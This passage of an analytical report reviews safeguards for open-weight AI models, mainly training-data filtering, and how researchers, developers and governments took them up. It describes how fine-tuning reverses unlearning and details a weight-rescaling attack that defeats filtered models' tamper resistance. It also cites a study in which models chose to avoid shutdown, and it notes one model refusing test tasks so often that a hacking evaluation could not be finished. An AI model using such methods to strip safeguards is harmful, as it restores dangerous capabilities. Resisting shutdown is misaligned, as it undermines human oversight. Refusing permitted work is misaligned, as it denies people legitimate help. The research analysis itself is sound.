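But resilience measures also have gaps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against harms from AI. They also found that known funding for these measures is small compared with investment in AI, and mentioned AISI grants of up to £200,000 per project, with a total of up to £4 million. Resilience offers less protection against sexual images of real people than against hacking or biological weapons, because hosting sites can detect and remove such images only after someone has made them. Governments therefore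 have a stronger reason to want durable safeguards in image generators, even if they expect to rely mostly on resilience against other harms.

### The evidence gap in the International AI Safety Reports

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Reports after the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs them. The independent experts who wrote the first edition had full control of its content and said they still disagreed on several major questions about AI risks and how to reduce them.

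In a November 2025 update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, described the available open-weight safeguards as "immature" and reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse unlearning. They thought filtering might prevent misuse more robustly, especially for complex tasks such as helping to build a weapon, but it seemed to work less well against simpler behaviour, such as writing offensive text. This agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis that filtering removes knowledge more reliably than general tendencies.

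In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe how well technical safeguards against the misuse of open-weight models work in the real world as a key evidence gap. Laboratory studies measure how much fine-tuning it takes to raise a model's score on a biology exam or make it comply with harmful requests, but governments want to know whether a safeguard reduces the number of people who cause harm. These could differ greatly, because a weak safeguard might still discourage most casual users, and a strong one might make no difference if users switch to another model.

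This gap is hard to close because nobody monitors private copies. Image generators may be the best place to start, since people misuse them often enough for researchers to count cases. Researchers could compare two similar open generators, one trained without nude images, and record how many modified versions of each appeared on hosting sites. They could also ask investigators which of the two had produced the abuse images found in their cases. The comparison would have to allow for differences in popularity, and for people who chose the unfiltered generator because the other was less useful to them.

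Elsewhere in the same chapter, Bengio, Clare and colleagues write less carefully that removing harmful training data can prevent adversarial fine-tuning "10 times more effectively" than later defences. Filtering cannot prevent anyone from fine-tuning a downloaded model. The figure matches one from O'Brien and colleagues, who compared how many training steps different safeguards withstood. The July 2026 Consensus is closer to that result because it applies the figure to a model's resistance to learning the biology removed from its training data.

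The February report also cites gpt-oss as evidence that developers have begun to adopt such techniques, and adds that fine-tuned versions stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability. That result is little evidence of how well filtering works, because OpenAI did not retrain gpt-oss on the documents it had filtered out.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including what people could do by fine-tuning them.

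### The numbered ranking in *AI Security Priorities*

Gekker and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular or the research organisation RAND, produced an actual ranking. They interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored possible priorities. Seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out.

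One published list ranks items by importance and another by cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranked first for importance, and a central collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness.

Neither top ten includes safeguards for open-weight models. The eighth most important item, a "tamper-proof secure weight module", is hardware to protect a model's weights from theft or misuse, so it would do nothing for a model whose developer had already published them.

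The omission is only weak evidence that experts consider the subject unimportant. Gekker and colleagues define AI security mainly as protecting AI systems, using AI to defend computers and controlling AI agents. Most misuse of open-weight models for biology or sexual images falls outside that definition. Hacking with open-weight models fits better, because the definition includes whether a model increases the risk of cyber-attacks. The workshop also had only 14 participants, so replacing a few of them could have changed the ranking.

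A similar scoring exercise would still be useful for the Singapore Consensus. If its contributors scored each research problem separately for importance, difficulty and neglect, funders could see whether the contributors preferred filtering, unlearning or better tests. Funders could also see disagreements that tend to be hidden in a jointly edited text.

### Researchers who also wrote the statements

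The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report share many writers. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and sat on the committees for both editions of the Consensus. Mindermann was a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus and an adviser on the Safety Report.

Casper's position matters most for open-weight models. He co-led the 2025 filtering study and was first author of the survey of open problems. He also belonged to the writing groups for the November 2025 update and the February 2026 Safety Report, and was a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus. The Consensus section on open-weight models cites work by Casper and colleagues six times and the filtering study once. The Consensus lists his affiliation as Harvard University and does not mention his part in the filtering study. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for that study, informally reviewed the 2026 Safety Report.

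Both 2026 statements give the tenfold figure, but they appear to rely on the same experiment rather than on independent evidence. Their agreement on priorities is not fully independent either, because some of the same people helped write both.

There are good reasons not to overstate this. Few people specialise in tamper resistance, and a statement written without them would probably be worse. Casper and colleagues were also frank about the weaknesses of both unlearning and filtering. More than 100 contributors had a chance to object to the Consensus, and outside reviewers examined the Safety Report.

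However, most of those contributors work on other subjects and may not have checked a page on open-weight models closely. That page omits some unfavourable evidence. It cites OpenAI's gpt-oss study on tampering tests but not the study's disappointing result for filtering, and it leaves out the study of Evo 2, the filtered genome model. The Consensus is therefore better evidence that experts consider the problem urgent than that filtering is a good solution.

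Gekker and colleagues were more open about a similar difficulty. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and standards for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. They disclosed this at the start, and RAND asked independent reviewers, who saw the disclosure, to look for bias in the methods and recommendations. The Singapore Consensus could likewise state which contributors had worked on the studies it cites.

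### Which government institutes took part

The 2025 Consensus lists three people from AISI, two each from the Japanese and Korean safety institutes, and one each from Singapore's institute, France's institute and the EU AI Office. The 2026 edition lists one from AISI, two from the Korean institute, and one each from the Japanese institute and the EU AI Office. It also includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body. The 2025 contributors took part as individuals, so they did not commit their institutes to anything.

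AISI has a larger role in the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat it shares with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Nine AISI staff worked on the 2026 edition. The secretariat supports the writers, who keep control of the content.

Neither edition of the Consensus identifies any contributor as working for CAISI or its predecessor. The 2026 Safety Report also does not list the United States among the countries that nominated advisers. American companies and universities supplied many contributors, so the statements include American expertise, but not the participation of the US institute that tests Chinese open-weight models.

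Little evidence suggests that CAISI's absence reflects a disagreement over methods. Its predecessor's January 2025 draft gave much the same advice as the 2026 Consensus on filtering, tamper resistance and testing. The Consensus also cites CAISI, but only for its work on standards for AI agents.

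## What the research changed among researchers, developers and governments

The filtering study's effects are easiest to trace among other researchers, because EleutherAI published the models and anyone who builds on them normally says so. Its effect on companies is much harder to establish, because several were already filtering their training data when the study appeared, and any that started later may have had other reasons.

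### An attack on the released models

EleutherAI invited outsiders to look for weaknesses in its filtered models. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) responded with *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, which examines the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered baseline. They argue that removing information from a model cannot by itself guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to put it back.

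Their attack relies on the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. To decide how much one word should influence the processing of another, a language model multiplies two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k. Multiplying every query by some number α and dividing every key by it leaves the result unchanged:

(αq) · (k/α) = q · k

The rescaled model gives the same answers as before but learns differently. With α = 8, plain gradient descent (the simplest training procedure) behaves as if the learning rate were 64 times lower for the query weights and 64 times higher for the key weights. The rescaling takes one pass over these weights and needs no data.

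Rosati and colleagues trained each version three times on biology questions from WMDP, for 293 steps each time. The table shows the average share of training questions and held-out questions answered correctly at the end, and the median number of steps before a model first got 60% of the training questions right.

| Model | α | Training questions | Held-back questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
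| Unfiltered | 1 (unchanged) | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Strong filter | 1 (unchanged) | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Strong filter | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. It could also make the unfiltered model look more durable than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured was an artifact of how the models were parameterized.

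The results do not fully support that conclusion. On the held-back questions, which better test whether a model has learned the subject, rescaling cut the gap from about 15 points to 6. Scores varied so much between runs that the remaining gap could be real or due to chance. The fairest comparison would be between the fastest-learning version of each model, but the results do not include an unfiltered model rescaled to learn faster. The attack was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study and used exam questions instead of papers. The mathematics covers plain gradient descent, and other training procedures need their own analysis.

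The theoretical part of the argument is stronger. If a filter catches every document in a harmful collection, the finished weights contain no information about that collection. Rosati and colleagues construct a simple model that contains no such information and still learns the unwanted behaviour in a single training step. A developer therefore can't cite a perfect filter as proof of durability. An auditor who counts fine-tuning steps should also test several rescaled versions of the model, because an attacker can rescale it with almost no effort.

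### Other uses of the models

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used the unfiltered model as a baseline to study a different question, whether training on so much text about AI behaving badly makes a model behave worse. Each of their training runs took about 20,000 H100-hours, so starting from an existing model saved them most of one run.

The researchers trained a second model on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. They trained two more on ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added. For one model, these documents described AI systems behaving well, and for the other, behaving badly. The researchers then gave the models situations with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown, and counted how often each model chose the bad one.

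The unfiltered model chose badly 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. Adding stories of bad behaviour raised the rate to 51%, while adding stories of good behaviour lowered it to 9%. On a separate set of questions with no matching documents, the good stories still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad ones had no effect. Adding good examples therefore helped far more than filtering, which fits the idea that filtering is better suited to knowledge than to general tendencies. However, choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

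Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, looked for a way to spread the benefits of safer pretraining to models that never had it. Pretraining is too expensive to repeat for every model, so they had a safely pretrained "teacher" correct an ordinary "student". The student writes an answer, and at each position the researchers compare the probabilities the two models give to possible next tokens. If p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) the teacher's, training reduces the sum over all candidate tokens of

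p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

This sum is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

The main experiment used Maini and colleagues' safety-pretrained model as the teacher. Fine-tuning the student on school mathematics afterwards raised the success rate of harmful requests by 5 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for a model given ordinary safety training. The student also kept much more general ability than the teacher had. In a further experiment, Shang and colleagues used one of EleutherAI's filtered models as the teacher and found that it made unlearning in another model more robust.

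If this worked well enough, developers could get some of the protection of filtering without retraining a large model from scratch. But the student has already learned the unwanted subject in pretraining, and learning from a teacher that lacks this knowledge may only suppress it, without removing it. Fine-tuning the student on the WMDP papers for thousands of steps, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their own models, would be a good way to test this.

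Other groups have adopted filtering but trained their own models. *DETER* treats filtering as the baseline to improve on, and Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at AISI, applied it to proteins. In October 2026, UK AISI summarised the protein study by calling filtering effective and selective "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", a more cautious view than it held in August 2025.

These uses come from a fairly small group of researchers. Kyle O'Brien and an AISI researcher both co-authored the study by Tice and colleagues. The rescaling attack is the most valuable check among them because it comes from a separate team that set out to challenge the original result.

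### What developers had disclosed, and when

Most of the large companies known to have filtered dangerous material did so too early for the 2025 study to have influenced them.

| Date | Developer | What it made public |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Meta | Filtering, in its paper on Llama 3 |
| By August 2025 | Google | Filtering, in its work on open models |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Weapons filters for gpt-oss, which cut several biology datasets by about half |
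| 19 August 2025 | Anthropic | An experiment with its classifiers, test scores and an unfiltered model for comparison |
| 24 October 2026 | Moonshot AI | Removal of security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, with scores for a version that kept the data |

When O'Brien and colleagues announced their results, they mentioned OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss and complained that none of the companies had described its methods, how much data it had removed or how this affected the finished model. At the end of that month, the UK AI Security Institute made much the same point about Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

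Anthropic published its experiment days after the 2025 study. Chen and colleagues had to build and compare classifiers and then train models from scratch, so they must have started well before the study came out. The two groups probably had the same idea independently. That would make their results stronger evidence that filtering works than if one group had imitated the other, because two teams using different methods both found an effect.

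By October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues had described filtering training data as widely used in commercial models, citing the Llama 3 and Gemma papers among others. Filtering is also the usual safeguard for open models of genomes and proteins. But the term can cover very different practices. A company that removes abusive websites from its training data is filtering, even though its model may still be trained on every virology paper on the web.

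The study would more plausibly lead to better disclosure than to filtering itself, since EleutherAI published its method, the share of documents removed and a matched unfiltered model. O'Brien has since asked people who describe filtering inside large companies for similar evidence. He wants to know how much dangerous ability a filter removed, how much related knowledge it also removed, and how carefully the company built it. Moonshot AI has come closest to answering the first question for a leading open-weight model.

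### Moonshot AI's filter for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, mostly by reinforcement learning.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company's model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as its later training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general data for a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

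Moonshot AI then compared the released model with a version trained with the security data left in. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel to run arbitrary code on the target. The version that kept the data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%.

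The released model therefore failed 19% of the time, twice as often as the unfiltered version (9.5%), but an attacker can try again. If all the tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the released model would succeed in about 43% of single attempts and the unfiltered version in about 54%. An attacker would then be more likely to succeed with five attempts on the released model than with three on the unfiltered version. This probably understates the filter's effect, because real tasks vary in difficulty and some may stay out of reach however often the model tries. Still, the extra effort for an attacker looks small.

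Maier also notes that the released model is substantially better at these tasks than Kimi K3, even without the security data. This supports the suspicion that hacking depends largely on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove from a coding model. The filter was also narrower than the one in the 2025 study. It covered only the later stages of training, so Kimi K3.1 Pro probably still has whatever Kimi K3 learned about security in pretraining. Maier doesn't describe any test of whether fine-tuning would restore the lost points.

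It is unclear what prompted Moonshot AI to curb the hacking ability of its new Kimi model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Moonshot argues that its model remains behind closed ones that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders inspect old software. The company could have made this argument about marginal risk without knowing of the 2025 study.

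Two other events may have mattered. In July, UK AISI and CAISI published joint findings on Kimi K3's hacking ability. A week before the announcement, China proposed export controls that, AsiaOne reports, would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. The draft controls were published too late to shape the training, though the company may have expected something like them. The July findings fit the timing better, but neither account of the release connects it to them.

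### Other open-weight releases in 2026

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that CAISI tested in July. GLM-5.2 refused none of the potentially harmful hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Z.ai did hold back the weights of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety work.

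Other companies are adding safeguards outside the model, according to The Next Web. The French company Mistral, for example, released a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against written rules, though anyone running a model can choose not to use it.

AISI and the Singapore Consensus both recommend that developers try to make a model dangerous by fine-tuning it before release. This still seems rare, and OpenAI's 2025 work on gpt-oss remains the most detailed example from a developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why such tests would help. Moonshot AI had both the filtered and unfiltered versions, so it could have fine-tuned the filtered one on security exercises and counted how many it took to close the 9.5-point gap. Outsiders would then have known whether the filtering caused a lasting loss of capability or one that could be reversed in a few hours.

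### What reached governments

The research's easiest route to trace into government is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned and which repeated the tenfold figure in February 2026. Ministers and officials who read the report will have seen the result in its most favourable form.

At a parliamentary hearing with AISI in October 2026, the MP Sarah Edwards also asked why developers need to train models on everything. She suggested limiting public-sector models to specific tasks, which would make it easier to contain what they do. This is close to the reasoning behind filtering, and a government could apply it when it buys models, without passing a law. But the suggestion is obvious enough that Edwards could easily have arrived at it without the study. It would also do little about the main problem, since people who misuse open-weight models don't get them through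 public procurement.

Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety on 30 June 2026, which the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce reproduces in *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. It commits AISI and the German AI Safety and Security Institute to closer cooperation. The two countries will share good practice in testing AI, including its implications for cyber security, and align their research priorities. This might lead German researchers to work on durable safeguards, but the statement mentions neither open-weight models nor filtering, so it is not evidence that the 2025 study influenced either government.

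The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of new models. It covers certain closed models and, The Next Web reports, has so far left out open ones. Open models would arguably benefit more from a review before release, because the developer of a closed model can still correct a mistake afterwards.

### Whether companies will rely on filtering too much

In the autumn of 2026, O'Brien wrote that he worried companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. He argued that developers of open-weight models were only just starting to invest in filtering, the simplest method, and had neglected the research needed for anything better. If developers fear that concern about dangerous capabilities could threaten the future of open models, he wrote, they should invest in that research immediately. He hopes they will, because he values open models as a resource for outside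 safety researchers.

Some readers disagreed with O'Brien. One had seen very little from open-model developers about filtering and asked which companies he meant. Another thought the concern was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models, which would do little harm either way. O'Brien cited Kimi K3.1 Pro. He said one could plausibly accuse Moonshot AI of making the model look safer than it is, since the measured effect was weak and the headlines left that out. He also thought it was hard to call such a capable model inconsequential. The reader replied that the weights Moonshot AI eventually published might belong to a weaker model than the one it had demonstrated.

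The first objection is stronger. Most open-weight developers have said too little about filtering to be easily accused of relying on it, and doing nothing is probably still the more common failure. Moonshot AI also published the numbers that make its filter look weak, and it defended the release mainly by comparing the model with closed ones. It would have had little reason to include that comparison if it wanted to present filtering as a complete solution.

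O'Brien's concern makes more sense as a prediction. Filtering requires few resources, leaves general ability almost unchanged and is easy to describe in a press release, while a fine-tuning test takes work and may produce an embarrassing result. A developer under pressure to act could reasonably be tempted to filter and skip the test. There is also no accepted test to hold developers to, and Hossain and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to say what precautions a developer should take before releasing a very capable model.
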